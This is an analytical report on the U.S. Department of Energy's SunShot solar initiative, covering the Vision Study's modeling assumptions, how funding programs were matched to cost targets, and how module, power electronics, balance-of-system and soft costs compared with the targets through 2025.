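The Department of Energy white paper describes these results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and its cost figures for other technologies as only placeholders. The total for solar still hardly changed in the later study, which has 22 percent less photovoltaic capacity in 2030 but enough additional CSP to make up nearly all of the lost output.

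DOE raised the rooftop targets between the two runs, which probably explains part of the fall in photovoltaics. The white paper also mentions no limit on how fast developers could build utility-scale plants, and such a limit mattered a great deal in the later study.

### The assumptions that matter most

The Vision Study's results depend heavily on what its authors assumed about solar's competitors and about the pace of construction:

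- Natural gas prices rise by about 50 percent by 2030. This follows the 2010 outlook of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency.
- There is no carbon price, but investors in new coal plants demand an extra 6 percentage points of return because of possible climate policy.
- Coal, gas and nuclear plants cost the same to build in 2050 as in 2010, and so do onshore wind farms.
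- The 30 percent federal tax credit for solar ends after 2016.
- Yearly installations of utility-scale plants can at most double in each two-year step and can't exceed 15 gigawatts a year.

The coal premium had the same effect as making new coal plants 41 percent more expensive to build. To account for financing and taxes, ReEDS multiplied a coal plant's construction price by 2.06 and a nuclear plant's by 1.46, although the two had the same construction and depreciation terms apart from the premium. The premium partly substituted for a carbon price, but it affected only new plants because existing ones had already been paid for.

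The limit on construction largely determined the result for 2030. The appendix tables of the Department of Energy's SunShot Vision Study list utility-scale photovoltaic capacity as 31 gigawatts in 2020, 106 in 2025, 181 in 2030, 256 in 2035 and 331 in 2040. Capacity grows by 75 gigawatts in each five-year period, which is exactly the maximum rate of 15 gigawatts a year. The 2030 figure is therefore the 2020 figure plus ten years of construction at that rate. The SunShot Vision Study set the limit to avoid booms followed by collapses, and acknowledges that it constrained the market before 2030. Because of the limit, the 2030 figure does not show how much solar would be worth building at one dollar per watt.

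### What happened when the analysts changed the prices

Appendix C of the study reports what happens to total solar capacity if prices fall by less than 75 percent.

| Price cut by 2020 | Utility-scale price | Solar capacity, 2030 | Solar capacity, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% (SunShot) | $1.00 | 330 GW | 715 GW |
| 62.5% | $1.50 | 270 GW | 470 GW |
| 50% | $2.00 | 130 GW | 200 GW |
| Reference | $2.51 | 40 GW | 100 GW |

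DOE's analysts concluded that deployment rises sharply once utility-scale prices fall below a threshold somewhere under $2.00 per watt. The study also partly answered a question the white paper had left open, whether a less ambitious target would have achieved most of the same result. At $1.50 per watt, the country would build 82 percent as much solar by 2030 as at one dollar, but only 66 percent as much by 2050. The difference in 2030 may be so small partly because the construction limit held back growth in the one-dollar case.

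The photovoltaic prices in NREL's evolutionary roadmap all lie between the same table's 50 and 62.5 percent cases, so ordinary progress would probably have led to between 130 and 270 gigawatts by 2030. That range is a fairer baseline than the reference scenario for estimating what the target would add. Measured from it, meeting the targets would add 60 to 200 gigawatts, compared with 290 from the reference scenario.

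Another case assumed larger improvements in wind, geothermal and other renewables as well. Solar capacity in 2050 fell by only 8 percent, to 655 gigawatts, while wind capacity more than doubled. DOE's analysts took this as a sign that wind and solar complement each other. But solar's share of generation fell by about a seventh, from 27 to 23 percent.

For the last case, the analysts used EIA's 2011 outlook, which made gas $1.50 to $2.00 cheaper per million British thermal units. Solar's share in 2050 fell only from 26.9 to 25.5 percent, because most of the additional gas generation replaced coal. The results therefore seem not to depend much on gas prices, but the appendix gives no figure for 2030, when cheap gas would probably have mattered more because solar was still competing mainly with gas plants. Appendix C also has no case without the coal premium or the construction limit, and none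 that combines cheap gas with a missed price target.

### Actual deployment up to 2026

By early 2026, the United States had somewhat more solar capacity than the SunShot scenario projected for 2025. Utility-scale plants had 152.5 gigawatts at the end of January, according to EIA figures in PV Tech's *Solar PV and wind account for record 17% of US electricity generation* (2026). Small-scale systems, mostly on roofs, had passed 60 gigawatts by February, according to pv magazine's *Solar and storage expected to drive 86 GW capacity surge* (2026).

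| | SunShot scenario, 2025 | SunShot scenario, 2030 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rooftop or small-scale capacity | 63 GW | 121 GW | Over 60 GW (February 2026) |
| Utility-scale capacity, including CSP | 118 GW | 209 GW | 152.5 GW (January 2026) |
| Total capacity | 182 GW | 329 GW | About 212 GW |
| Solar generation | About 340 TWh | 642 TWh | 385 TWh (2025) |
| Solar share of generation | About 8% | 13.8% | 8.5% (2025) |

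The actual generation figures come from pv magazine's *US solar generation reaches 385 TWh in 2025 as power demand rises* (2026). The study does not give generation for 2025, so the table uses an estimate based on the study's capacity for that year and its output per gigawatt in 2030. The real lead in capacity is probably larger than it appears, because EIA measures the AC power that plants can deliver to the grid, while the study's photovoltaic capacity is probably in DC watts, like its prices.

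At the current pace, the country would pass 329 gigawatts before 2030, which would require adding about 30 gigawatts a year from early 2026. Small-scale systems grew by more than 6 gigawatts in the year to February 2026, according to pv magazine. Developers added 27.2 gigawatts of utility-scale solar in 2025 and planned to add 43.4 in 2026, according to pv magazine's *Solar, storage to lead record 86 GW of US capacity in 2026* (2026). Plans can slip, but in June 2026 EIA still expected utility-scale capacity that summer to be 20 percent higher than the summer before, according to DiGangi's *Solar capacity up 20% from last summer* (2026).

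Reaching 14 percent of generation is harder, because electricity demand has started to grow again. US plants already generated 4,522 terawatt-hours in 2025, almost as much as the study projected for 2030. If generation grows by 1.7 percent a year, as demand has since 2020 according to pv magazine's *Solar and wind reach record 17% of US power generation* (2026), solar would have to supply about 680 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its output would need to rise by 59 terawatt-hours a year, less than the 85 it gained in 2025.

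This record shows that the scenario's pace of construction was practical and that the limit of 15 gigawatts a year was too low. It does not show that SunShot caused the growth. It also does not confirm the study's central claim, that solar at the target prices would spread this far without subsidy, because Congress extended the tax credit that the study assumed would end after 2016.

The rest of the grid also developed very differently from the SunShot scenario, so the close match for solar is partly luck. Wind farms generated 464 terawatt-hours in 2025, about twice the scenario's figure for 2030. Gas supplied just under 40 percent of electricity, compared with about 22 percent in the scenario for 2030, and coal supplied just over 16 percent, compared with 34 percent. In the scenario, CSP plants with heat storage do much of the balancing, and there are only 29 gigawatts of other storage in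 2030. By early 2026, batteries alone had reached 44.6 gigawatts.

The decline of coal matters most for the study's estimate of avoided emissions. In 2050, the SunShot scenario has 804 terawatt-hours less coal power than the reference scenario, more than all US coal plants generated in 2025. Even if solar reaches 27 percent of generation, it may therefore not avoid the 760 million tons of carbon dioxide a year that DOE projected, because most of the coal plants it was supposed to replace may never exist.

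## How the component targets were matched to funding programs

The U.S. Department of Energy used a 2012 chart titled "SunShot Funding Philosophy" to show how it planned to achieve the price cuts. The chart starts with the 2010 price of a home solar system, $5.71 per watt, and divides the fall to the $1.50 target into five cuts. Under each cut, the chart lists the funding programs meant to produce it.

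| Cut | $/W | Share of total | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft costs | 2.04 | 48% | Plug and Play, Rooftop Solar Challenge, $2-per-watt prize, Solar Forecasting, Instructor Training Network, software to cut BOS costs, Incubator (soft-cost round) |
| Module manufacturing | 1.02 | 24% | PV Manufacturing Initiative, SUNPATH, PV Supply Chain, Regional Testing Centers, Incubator |
| Module efficiency | 0.59 | 14% | Next-Gen PV, F-PACE, BRIDGE, Incubator |
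| Power electronics | 0.30 | 7% | Solar ADEPT, SEGIS-AC, Incubator |
| BOS hardware | 0.27 | 6% | BOS-X, SEGIS-AC, High Penetration PV |

The two module cuts together make up 38 percent of the cost gap, the difference between the 2010 price and the target.

The chart links programs to targets only loosely, with no budgets and no figure for how many cents each program should save. At least five of its 18 programs are older than the one-dollar target, so DOE must have sorted them under the new targets afterwards. DOE had run the Incubator since 2007 and announced the calls for PV Supply Chain in 2008, High Penetration PV in 2009 and the PV Manufacturing Initiative in April 2010. The Instructor Training Network began with stimulus money from the Recovery Act.

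Some programs also changed categories between versions of the chart. *Energizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies* (2012), the Department of Energy's slides for a SunShot summit in Denver that June, lists Plug and Play and Solar Forecasting under BOS hardware instead of soft costs. Neither category suits Solar Forecasting, which used cameras to predict cloud cover 15 to 30 minutes ahead. This helps grid operators but doesn't change what a homeowner pays for panels.

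SunShot's main goal was for utility-scale plants, where the gap looks different. The Department of Energy (2014) published a similar chart for these plants in a budget summary, which starts from $3.80 per watt but doesn't show funding programs. The department's slides from January 2012 start from the same total but divide it differently.

| Part | 2010 price, 2012 slides | Share of gap | 2010 price, 2014 summary | Share of gap | Target |
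| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module | 1.70 | 43% | 1.95 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Power electronics | 0.22 | 4% | 0.29 | 7% | 0.10 |
| BOS | 1.88 | 53% | 1.56 | 41% | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.80 | | 3.80 | | 1.00 |

Anyone setting priorities would have put BOS first based on the 2012 slides and modules first based on the 2014 summary. The 2014 summary also divides the 40-cent BOS target, which the Vision Study had left whole, into 18 cents for hardware and 22 for soft costs. With that division, soft costs make up 35 percent of the utility-scale gap, compared with 48 percent for homes. DOE based its funding chart on home systems, the market in which soft costs made up the largest share of the gap.

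### Programs for soft costs

The Rooftop Solar Challenge followed directly from the three-way split. In its funding announcement, the Department of Energy (DOE) divides system costs into modules, power electronics and balance of system (BOS), and notes that it had asked the public for ideas on BOS in December 2010. More than 18,000 local jurisdictions in the United States had their own permitting rules, and more than 5,000 utilities had their own procedures for connecting systems. To address this, DOE funded 22 teams of local governments, utilities and other groups to adopt common procedures, each across an area with at least 500,000 people.

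According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2013 Congressional Budget Request* (2012), the teams had to report how long a permit took and what it cost, both at the start and after a year. They did not have to reach a particular price. DOE would then combine the best practices into a national model. It planned to spend $25 million on expanding the program in fiscal year 2013.

Permitting could become much faster where officials cooperated. The Department of Energy's *Solar Energy Technologies FY14 Budget At-a-Glance* reports that Broward County, Florida, used online permits to cut a process of several months to about 30 minutes, but it doesn't convert that time saving into cents per watt.

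Plug and Play was meant to avoid much of this paperwork by changing the product. DOE planned to spend $10 million on systems that could test themselves and communicate with the grid, so that towns might need fewer inspections or none. Power Magazine's *Soft Costs a Focus in Drive to Cut Solar Energy’s Price* reports that Chu compared them with gas water heaters, which a plumber could install without a special permit even though gas is more dangerous than a solar panel.

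The proposed prize was the only soft-cost program on the chart whose name included a price requirement. A team would have to install about 1,000 home systems, or 5 megawatts, at $2 per watt without subsidies. The first team to do so would receive $5 million, the second $3 million and the third $2 million. DOE noted that German home systems already sold for about $2.44 per watt, so the required price was 18 percent lower than Germany's. It was still 50 cents per watt above the SunShot target.

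### Programs for modules

F-PACE, the Foundational Program to Advance Cell Efficiency, supported work on the gap between laboratory cells and factory-made cells. In September 2011, DOE awarded it $35.8 million for 18 projects (Flin 2011). Next-Gen PV, which funded research into new kinds of cell, received $22.2 million in the same round. BRIDGE, which was closer to basic science, gave solar researchers access to the instruments and staff of national laboratories.

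DOE's 2013 budget request also set a goal for this research: a prototype module by December 2013, made of thin-film materials or a thin layer of silicon, with an efficiency above 21 percent. This goal matched the white paper's prediction that conventional silicon would not be cheap enough, so DOE was choosing research partly on the basis of a forecast that proved wrong.

SUNPATH, short for Scaling Up Nascent PV at Home, had the clearest connection to a component target. It offered up to $25 million per company and $50 million in all to manufacturers that were ready to go from a pilot line to a first commercial factory. The Department of Energy lists these requirements:

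- a cost per watt 15 percent below that of the industry leader
- significant progress toward the 50-cent module
- a lifetime of more than 25 years
- enough efficiency to keep BOS costs low

The last requirement accounted for the effect of module efficiency on BOS costs, which the 50-cent target did not. The first requirement was weaker than it looks, because if the industry leader's cost was 70 cents per watt, a company could qualify at about 60 cents, well above the module target. If the leader's cost then fell by 15 percent while the company was building its factory, the company would lose its advantage.

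The largest award, $25 million, went to the French company Soitec for a factory that could make 200 megawatts of modules a year. U.S. Department of Energy slides also list $5 million for Solar Junction, which made highly efficient cells for concentrated sunlight, and $7 million for 1366 Technologies, which planned a 40-megawatt line for silicon wafers made without sawing. Such wafers later gained little of the market.

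Under the larger PV Manufacturing Initiative, DOE planned to spend about $125 million over five years on two research centers, one on each coast, where companies could share equipment and develop production methods.

### Programs for electronics and hardware

DOE divided its power electronics work between Solar ADEPT, an ARPA-E program that developed materials and devices, and SEGIS-AC, which worked on complete systems. DOE's *Solar Energy Grid Integration Systems* gives SEGIS-AC's budget as $25.9 million for eight projects. The program was meant to let the grid accept more solar power as well as to reduce costs. An inverter that helps stabilize the grid may cost more than a simpler one, so SEGIS-AC could have succeeded technically without contributing to the 30-cent cut.

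BOS-X, which sought "extreme" cost reductions in BOS hardware, received $42.4 million over three years. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Solar Technology Award Selections for the SunShot Initiative* (2011) lists a varied set of projects. Cascade Engineering received about $600,000 to develop plastic racks for commercial roofs. Dow Chemical received $12.8 million, about 30% of the program's funding, for solar panels built into roofing, and Carlisle Construction Materials received $4.6 million for a similar idea.

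Solar roofing was hard to assign to one component, but DOE had to put the project under a single heading. If a panel replaces ordinary shingles, part of its price pays for a roof the owner would have bought anyway. The saving depends on when the house needs a new roof, and it is spread across module, hardware and labor costs.

The Incubator, which helped small companies turn a laboratory idea into a prototype, appears under four of the five cuts. According to PV Tech's *Energy Department announces US$12 million to bring solar technologies to market*, DOE widened the program in a later round to cover soft costs as well as hardware.

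### Shares of the gap and shares of the money

DOE's budget lines can be grouped into three parts that roughly match the chart. Photovoltaic research and manufacturing mostly concerned modules. The systems integration line covered power electronics, BOS hardware and grid research, and soft costs had their own line. The table leaves out concentrating solar power and the running costs of NREL's site. It combines the 2012 figures with those in the 2014 summary and in DOE's *FY17 Budget At-a-Glance* (2016).

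| Part | Residential gap | Utility-scale gap | Money, 2012 | Money, 2012 to 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modules | 38% | 52% | 67% | 59% |
| Power electronics and BOS hardware | 14% | 13% | 20% | 24% |
| Soft costs | 48% | 35% | 13% | 18% |

Over the five years, DOE had about $1.02 billion for photovoltaics and allotted about $180 million of it to soft costs. Soft costs received about half of what their share of the utility-scale gap would suggest, and little more than a third of what their share of the residential gap would suggest.

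These percentages are rough. Some of the manufacturing money went to products other than modules, and Solar ADEPT is left out because ARPA-E had its own budget. The percentages depend even more on how soft costs are defined. In its 2013 budget request, the Department of Energy listed $10.6 million for "market barriers" in fiscal year 2012. A year later, it put soft-cost spending for fiscal year 2012 at $31.9 million. The second figure probably includes work such as permitting software, which the department had classified in the 2013 request by how close a technology was to the market.

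The September 2011 awards show a similar pattern. Flin puts the total at more than $145 million in six categories. Cell research, next-generation photovoltaics, SEGIS-AC and BOS-X together received about $126 million, so soft costs can't have received much more than $19 million. DOE awarded about $1.6 million for each cent it wanted to cut from residential BOS hardware costs, and at most about $90,000 for each cent it wanted to cut from soft costs. This was only one round of awards, and the Rooftop Solar Challenge was separate, but adding even $25 million for that program to the soft-cost figure would leave a sevenfold difference.

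DOE later tried to direct a larger share of its photovoltaic money to soft costs. For fiscal year 2014, it requested $61.1 million for them, which would have been 24 percent of the total. Congress provided $42.6 million, or 22 percent. The share was still 19 percent in 2016, but DOE's request for 2017 would have lowered it to 10 percent.

By the end of 2013, module prices had fallen so far that modules made up only 13 percent of the remaining utility-scale cost gap, while soft costs made up 64 percent. In fiscal year 2015, modules still received 52 percent of the photovoltaic funding and soft costs 23 percent. To keep its spending in line with the gap, DOE would have had to recalculate the shares every year.

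### Reasons for the mismatch

DOE should have aimed to spend each additional dollar where it would reduce the system price most. Spending in proportion to the gap would not necessarily have been better, because research may barely affect a large cost.

Chu acknowledged in Denver that most soft-cost problems were local and that DOE could do only a limited amount about them, according to Power Magazine. Germany was evidence that soft costs could be much lower without new technology. Owners there registered a home system on a one-page online form in about 15 minutes, and they needed no permit if the house met the building code. DOE could pay American towns to study a simpler process, but it couldn't require them to adopt one.

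Work on soft costs is also cheaper than building factories. The Department of Energy gave Clean Power Finance $3 million for an online database of permit requirements, less than half of what it gave 1366 Technologies for a single production line. A smaller budget for soft costs could therefore have paid for as many projects. But other soft costs, such as financing, installation labor and finding customers, also had to fall, and the low cost of permit projects is weak evidence of what work on those would cost.

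The argument about private investment is harder to assess. In the white paper, Department of Energy (DOE) staff wrote that private investors preferred technologies they could sell within two to four years, and that the financial crisis had made them even more cautious. This supports public funding for early cell research, but the case for SUNPATH was about a later stage. American companies attracted 76 percent of the world's venture capital and private equity for solar in 2010 but only 9 percent of its debt finance, which pays for most factories. DOE wanted to help companies bridge this funding gap.

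But on price alone, the same facts also gave DOE a good case for moving more federal money from module factories to soft costs. Investors elsewhere, especially in China, were already paying for enormous module factories, and American developers could buy the resulting modules. An additional $25 million from DOE would hardly change the world price. Imports could not lower the cost of American building permits, and a company that persuaded one town to simplify its rules would have to share the benefit with every competitor.

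But DOE had goals besides price. Its 2013 request lists the questions by which it wanted people to judge the program. One is about the cost of electricity, and the others are about American manufacturing, jobs, deployment and global competitiveness. SUNPATH makes more sense as industrial policy than as the cheapest route to a 50-cent module.

DOE mixed the two purposes when it defended the budget. It justified shifting money toward manufacturing by noting that modules made up 50 percent of the one-dollar target. By the same reasoning, soft costs, which made up 43 percent of the residential target, should have received far more money than they did.

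### Who chose the programs

Before SunShot began, DOE staff considered four ways to organize the work. The Department of Energy white paper compares them in an appendix.

| Model | Main advantage | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEMATECH, a semiconductor research consortium founded by US companies with military funding | Research stays close to the industry's needs | Solar companies might refuse to share production methods |
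| Skunk Works, Lockheed's aircraft design group | A creative team works quickly with few restrictions | Depends on one company and on exceptional leaders |
| Hubs, which unite researchers and companies | DOE could set them up quickly | Not designed to meet a fixed price by a fixed date |
| The Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves | Tight management of scientists working on a practical problem | Very expensive, and it never had to make a commercial product |

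DOE kept the work inside the department under a joint management team, rather than adopting any of the four for SunShot as a whole. The 2013 request describes a team of four leaders from the solar program, two program managers from ARPA-E and two from the Office of Science. A staff member would propose a funding call in a short paper, and the team would debate it and vote on whether to issue it. SEMATECH had a smaller role, as a partner in the East Coast manufacturing center.

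The three groups under the team were divided by component, so each part of the one-dollar target had people responsible for it. The groups also contributed to a common technology roadmap. But each vote on a funding call covered only one proposal, and the budget request describes no rule for dividing money among the components. The team could therefore approve a series of good proposals and still neglect a large part of the gap.

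The way DOE presented its budget made such neglect harder to notice. In February 2012, it divided the solar budget by stage of development, from early research to market barriers. In slides from the following month, the Department of Energy (2012) lists modules, manufacturing, concentrating solar power, power electronics and balance of system. Both are reasonable, but only the second breakdown can be compared with the price targets.

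According to the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), five funding calls from before SunShot took an average of 56 weeks, while five from 2011, under the new organization, took an average of 28. Faster decisions were useful because module prices could change greatly within a year. Competition was also strong in one call, for which DOE received 202 letters of intent and made 18 awards after three experts had reviewed each full application.

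### Failures and DOE's evaluations

DOE openly described one failure that predated SunShot. In 2007, it supported BP Solar's work on casting large single crystals of silicon, a cheaper method than growing them slowly from a melt. A prototype cell reached an efficiency of 20 percent. BP Solar then closed its US operations because of Chinese competition, before bringing the method into production. Chinese companies improved the technology, and by 2012 DOE thought they might soon manufacture it.

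Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. If the research led to cheaper modules anywhere, it helped American developers reach one dollar per watt, but it did nothing for American manufacturing. The chart labels the manufacturing cut "PV Made in the USA" and puts both aims under it, so it doesn't show which aim a project served.

DOE also criticized some of its own laboratory work. The efficiency of cadmium telluride cells had hardly risen for about ten years, and in the January 2012 slides DOE associated this with NREL's focus on incremental improvements. It replaced that work with a program aimed at 23 percent efficiency and named it after Michael Jordan, who wore number 23. In its 2013 request, DOE acknowledged that not all of the Incubator's first 24 companies had succeeded but didn't say how many had failed. It later marked the BOS-X projects "inactive", which may mean only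 that their three years of funding had ended.

For the Incubator as a whole, DOE cited private investment. Its 2013 request says $59 million of federal money had helped the 24 companies raise more than $1.3 billion, or over $20 for every public dollar. The ratio had fallen to about $16 by March 2014, when DOE had spent about $104 million and the private total was "more than $1.7 billion". Neither ratio measures success against the price targets, because a company can raise a lot of money without ever selling a cheap module. Investors might also have backed some of these companies without federal money.

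DOE evaluated the whole portfolio mainly by market prices. It tracked what residential, commercial and utility-scale systems cost each year and counted the decline as progress toward its goals. It put that progress at 60 percent by the end of 2013. Prices were a sound measure of whether the country was approaching the targets, but they could not show how much the programs had contributed, because the expansion of Chinese factories would have lowered prices even without SunShot. DOE recognized part of this problem in its 2013 request, where it promised to develop a separate measure of what taxpayers gained from the research.

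The Rooftop Solar Challenge was easier to evaluate because its teams recorded permit times and costs before and after their changes. But DOE would still have needed similar figures from towns outside the program to know how much permitting would have improved without it.

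## What happened to the total and to each component

In NREL's cost model, the cost of a large utility-scale plant fell below one dollar per watt in early 2017, three years before the deadline. The prices developers reported for finished plants had also fallen below that level by 2020. Modules and power electronics ended up much cheaper than their targets. Balance of system costs stayed above their 40-cent target, but the savings on modules and electronics covered the difference. Home systems missed their target by a wide margin and remain above it.

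The table gives modeled costs, except in the target column, for a 100-megawatt plant in 2010 dollars per DC watt.

| Part ($/W) | 2020 target | 2010 | 2015 | Early 2017 | Early 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module | 0.50 | 2.12 | 0.59 | 0.31 | about 0.24 |
| Power electronics | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 | see BOS |
| BOS | 0.40 | 2.42 | 1.04 | 0.61 | about 0.54, with electronics |
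| of which hardware | | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.22 | |
| of which soft costs | | 1.76 | 0.70 | 0.39 | |
| Total | 1.00 | 4.78 | 1.73 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The figures for 2010 to 2017 come from *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmark* (Fu, Feldman and colleagues, 2017), which calculated them by adding up equipment, labor, land, taxes, overhead and profit for a plant with one-axis trackers. Its 2010 benchmark covers the last quarter of 2009. The 2025 total comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks*, which gives $1.12 in 2024 dollars for a similar plant at current market prices. Consumer prices rose about 44 percent between 2010 and 2024, so this equals 78 cents in 2010 dollars.

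The 2025 split is a rough estimate. *Commercial PV*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly NREL), puts the 2024 market price of modules at 34 cents per watt. If that figure is in 2024 dollars, it equals about 24 cents in 2010 dollars, which leaves 54 cents for everything else.

### The 2017 claim

In September 2017, DOE announced an "average price" of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. This was a modeled levelized cost, not an average of what utilities were paying. Fu and colleagues had calculated it for a 100-megawatt tracking plant in Kansas City without the federal tax credit, and their exact result was 5.6 cents in 2017 dollars.

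The result was 6.1 cents for a plant on fixed mounts, the type for which DOE had set the one-dollar target. Fu and colleagues used fixed plants for their yearly benchmark up to 2015 and tracking plants for 2016 and 2017, because most developers had switched to trackers. Changing the benchmark was reasonable, but it moved the result from just above 6.0 cents to clearly below it.

NREL raised the residential goal from 9 to 10 cents and the commercial goal from 7 to 7.8 cents to account for inflation since 2010. It left the utility-scale goal at 6 cents because wholesale electricity prices had been flat or falling. Adjusted for inflation, the utility-scale goal would have been about 6.7 cents, and both types of plant would have met it.

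Cheaper financing also lowered the cost of electricity. The assumptions in the 2017 benchmark imply a cost of capital of about 3.9 percent after tax and inflation, compared with 5.5 percent in the Vision Study. Using the older rate in the levelized cost formula adds about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the tracking plant would have produced electricity at about 6.5 cents in 2017 dollars, or 5.8 cents in 2010 dollars. DOE's claim therefore holds under the older financing terms only if the goal is also adjusted for inflation.

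The claim was also based on average sunlight. The same tracking plant would have produced electricity for 4.4 cents in Phoenix and 6.1 cents in New York. Fu and colleagues also listed results for 12 places using local construction costs. Electricity from a tracking plant cost less than 6 cents in all of them except Newark, New Jersey, while electricity from a fixed plant cost more than 6 cents in Newark, Orlando and Kona, Hawaii. Most of the 12 places are sunny, so the list probably makes solar look cheaper than it typically was.

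Whether the industry had also reached one dollar per watt depends on the plant.

| Plant | Kind of figure | Dollars of the time | 2010 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MW, fixed, early 2017 | Modeled cost | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 100 MW, tracking, early 2017 | Modeled cost | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 29 MW, fixed, early 2017 | Modeled cost | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 37 MW, tracking, early 2017 | Modeled cost | 1.25 | 1.09 |
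| Average project finished in 2018 | Reported price | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Average project finished in 2024 | Reported price | 1.22 | 0.85 |

(NREL's conversion to 2010 dollars assumes slightly more inflation than the yearly averages of consumer prices. With those averages, the 100-megawatt tracking plant would cost 99 cents.)

The 29- and 37-megawatt plants, the average sizes for fixed and tracking systems in 2015, still cost slightly more per watt than the target. The model also assumes non-union labor and leaves out the extra fee that many developers charge. The reported 2018 price comes from Berkeley Lab via pv magazine's *Utility scale solar power as cheap as 70¢ per watt* (2019), and the 2024 price comes from Berkeley Lab's *Utility-Scale Solar* (2025). The cheapest fifth of the 2018 projects cost 97 cents per watt or less, about 84 cents in 2010 dollars. Berkeley Lab's median for 2020 was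 $1.1 per watt, about 93 cents in 2010 dollars, so typical reported prices, adjusted for inflation, fell below a dollar between 2018 and 2020.

Reported prices normally lag behind modeled costs. *Photovoltaic System Pricing Trends* (Feldman, Barbose and colleagues, 2013) compared the two for fixed utility-scale plants in 2012 and found a modeled cost of $2.50 per watt and an average reported price of $3.35, both in 2012 dollars. Developers of large plants may sign contracts more than a year before they finish building, so a reported price partly reflects older module prices. Many of the actual plants were also much smaller than the modeled one. The average reported price for plants above 10 megawatts was $3.08.

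DOE's claim was therefore correct for the electricity cost of a large, well-financed plant in average sunlight, but a year or more early for the installed price of a typical plant.

### Which parts met their targets

In the modeled tracking plant of early 2017, modules cost 19 cents per watt less than their target and power electronics 5 cents less, while BOS cost 21 cents more. The module savings offset most of the BOS overrun, and the power electronics savings brought the total to 3 cents under one dollar per watt.

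Part of that 21-cent overrun came from trackers and less efficient modules, and had little to do with BOS suppliers or installers. About 7 cents paid for trackers, which the original target did not include. The modules were 17.5 percent efficient, while the white paper had called for at least 25 percent. If the cost per watt of racks, wiring and installation labor falls in proportion to module area, 25-percent modules would have saved a fixed plant about 8 cents. That leaves 6 cents of the overrun, though the true remainder is probably larger because some wiring and labor doesn't depend on area.

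Soft costs were further from their target than hardware. DOE's 2014 budget summary had divided the 40 cents into 18 for BOS hardware and 22 for soft costs. By that division, hardware was 4 cents over its target in early 2017, even with trackers, and soft costs were 17 cents over. But soft costs had fallen by 78 percent since late 2009, nearly as much as the whole plant (80 percent) and more than BOS hardware (67 percent). DOE called soft costs "stubborn" in its 2017 announcement, but that description does not fit utility-scale plants well.

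The yearly changes are less reliable than the overall decline. In the benchmark, installation labor falls from 44 to 21 cents between 2013 and 2014 while other soft costs rise by 11 cents, which looks partly like a change in classification. BOS then falls by 37 cents between 2015 and 2016, and changes to the model may account for some of that drop.

Whether BOS missed its target also depends on which target is used. *On the Path to SunShot* (Woodhouse, Jones-Albertus and colleagues, 2016) gives DOE's revised division as 40 cents per watt for modules, 10 for inverters and 60 for BOS, in 2015 dollars.

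| Part (2010 $/W) | Original target | Revised target | Fixed plant, early 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Power electronics | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BOS | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.90 |

All three components met their revised targets. Inflation between 2010 and 2015 accounts for nearly all of the increase in the total target from $1.00 to $1.10, although Jones-Albertus and colleagues attributed it to cheaper financing and better reliability. DOE's main change was to move about 15 cents to BOS, mostly from modules. It did so after module prices had fallen to about 65 cents in 2015 dollars, when it could already see which component was ahead. Meeting the revised BOS target is therefore weaker evidence of good planning than meeting the original one would have been.

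The original division was a poor forecast of where the savings would come from, but this did little harm because a developer pays only the total. The total could still have missed its target if the component errors had all gone the same way. Modules cost 57 cents per watt in early 2016, about the same as they had since late 2012. If they had stayed at that price for another year, the tracking plant of early 2017 would have cost $1.23 per watt, and DOE could not have announced success.

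The division was more useful for showing where the remaining cost was. BOS made up 51 percent of the modeled cost in 2010 and 63 percent in early 2017, so further savings on modules could lower the total by less and less. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The SunShot 2030 Goals* gives an example for 2030 in which modules cost 30 cents and BOS costs 55 cents. These add up to the stated system cost of 85 cents, so the BOS figure must include power electronics.

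DOE has since stopped measuring the cost of every part in dollars per watt, a unit that made the cost of the racks supporting the modules depend on module efficiency. Its current cost model uses the unit that best fits each item, such as dollars per square meter for racks.

### Home systems

For home systems, cheap modules could not make up for the cost of the other components. The figures in the table, except the targets, are again modeled costs in 2010 dollars.

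| Part ($/W) | 2020 target | 2010 | 2015 | Early 2017 | Early 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module | 0.54 | 2.26 | 0.63 | 0.31 | |
| Power electronics | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | |
| BOS hardware | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.31 | |
| Soft costs | 0.65 | 3.21 | 1.61 | 1.67 | |
| Total | 1.50 | 6.36 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.05 |

In early 2017, soft costs alone were higher than the target for the entire system. Excluding modules, a residential system still cost $2.14 per watt. Soft costs roughly halved by late 2013 but then stayed between $1.52 and $1.67 per watt, while the price of modules fell by half.

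Some hardware changes also raised costs. Fu and colleagues list extra components for rapid shutdown, a safety feature, among the reasons for higher costs in 2017. Microinverters, small inverters attached to each module, generally cost more than a single inverter for a whole string of modules. Their share of the residential market grew from 25 percent in 2012 to 41 percent in 2015, according to Woodhouse and colleagues. Inverter prices still fell, but they remained above the target.

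NREL reported that home systems were 86 percent of the way to their 2020 electricity-cost goal. The cost in Kansas City had fallen from 51.8 to 15.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was 36.1 cents of the 41.8-cent drop needed to reach the goal of 10 cents. Electricity from a home system still cost 57 percent more than the goal. The federal tax credit would have brought the cost down to exactly 10 cents, but DOE's goal excluded the credit.

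Feldman and colleagues reported that in 2012, the median system of up to 10 kilowatts cost $5.03 per watt in the United States and $2.35 in Germany before tax. They attributed the gap largely to soft costs. By early 2025, the American benchmark had fallen to $2.95 in 2024 dollars, or $2.05 in 2010 dollars. This was still 37 percent above the SunShot target, five years after the deadline.

### How much of the fall SunShot caused

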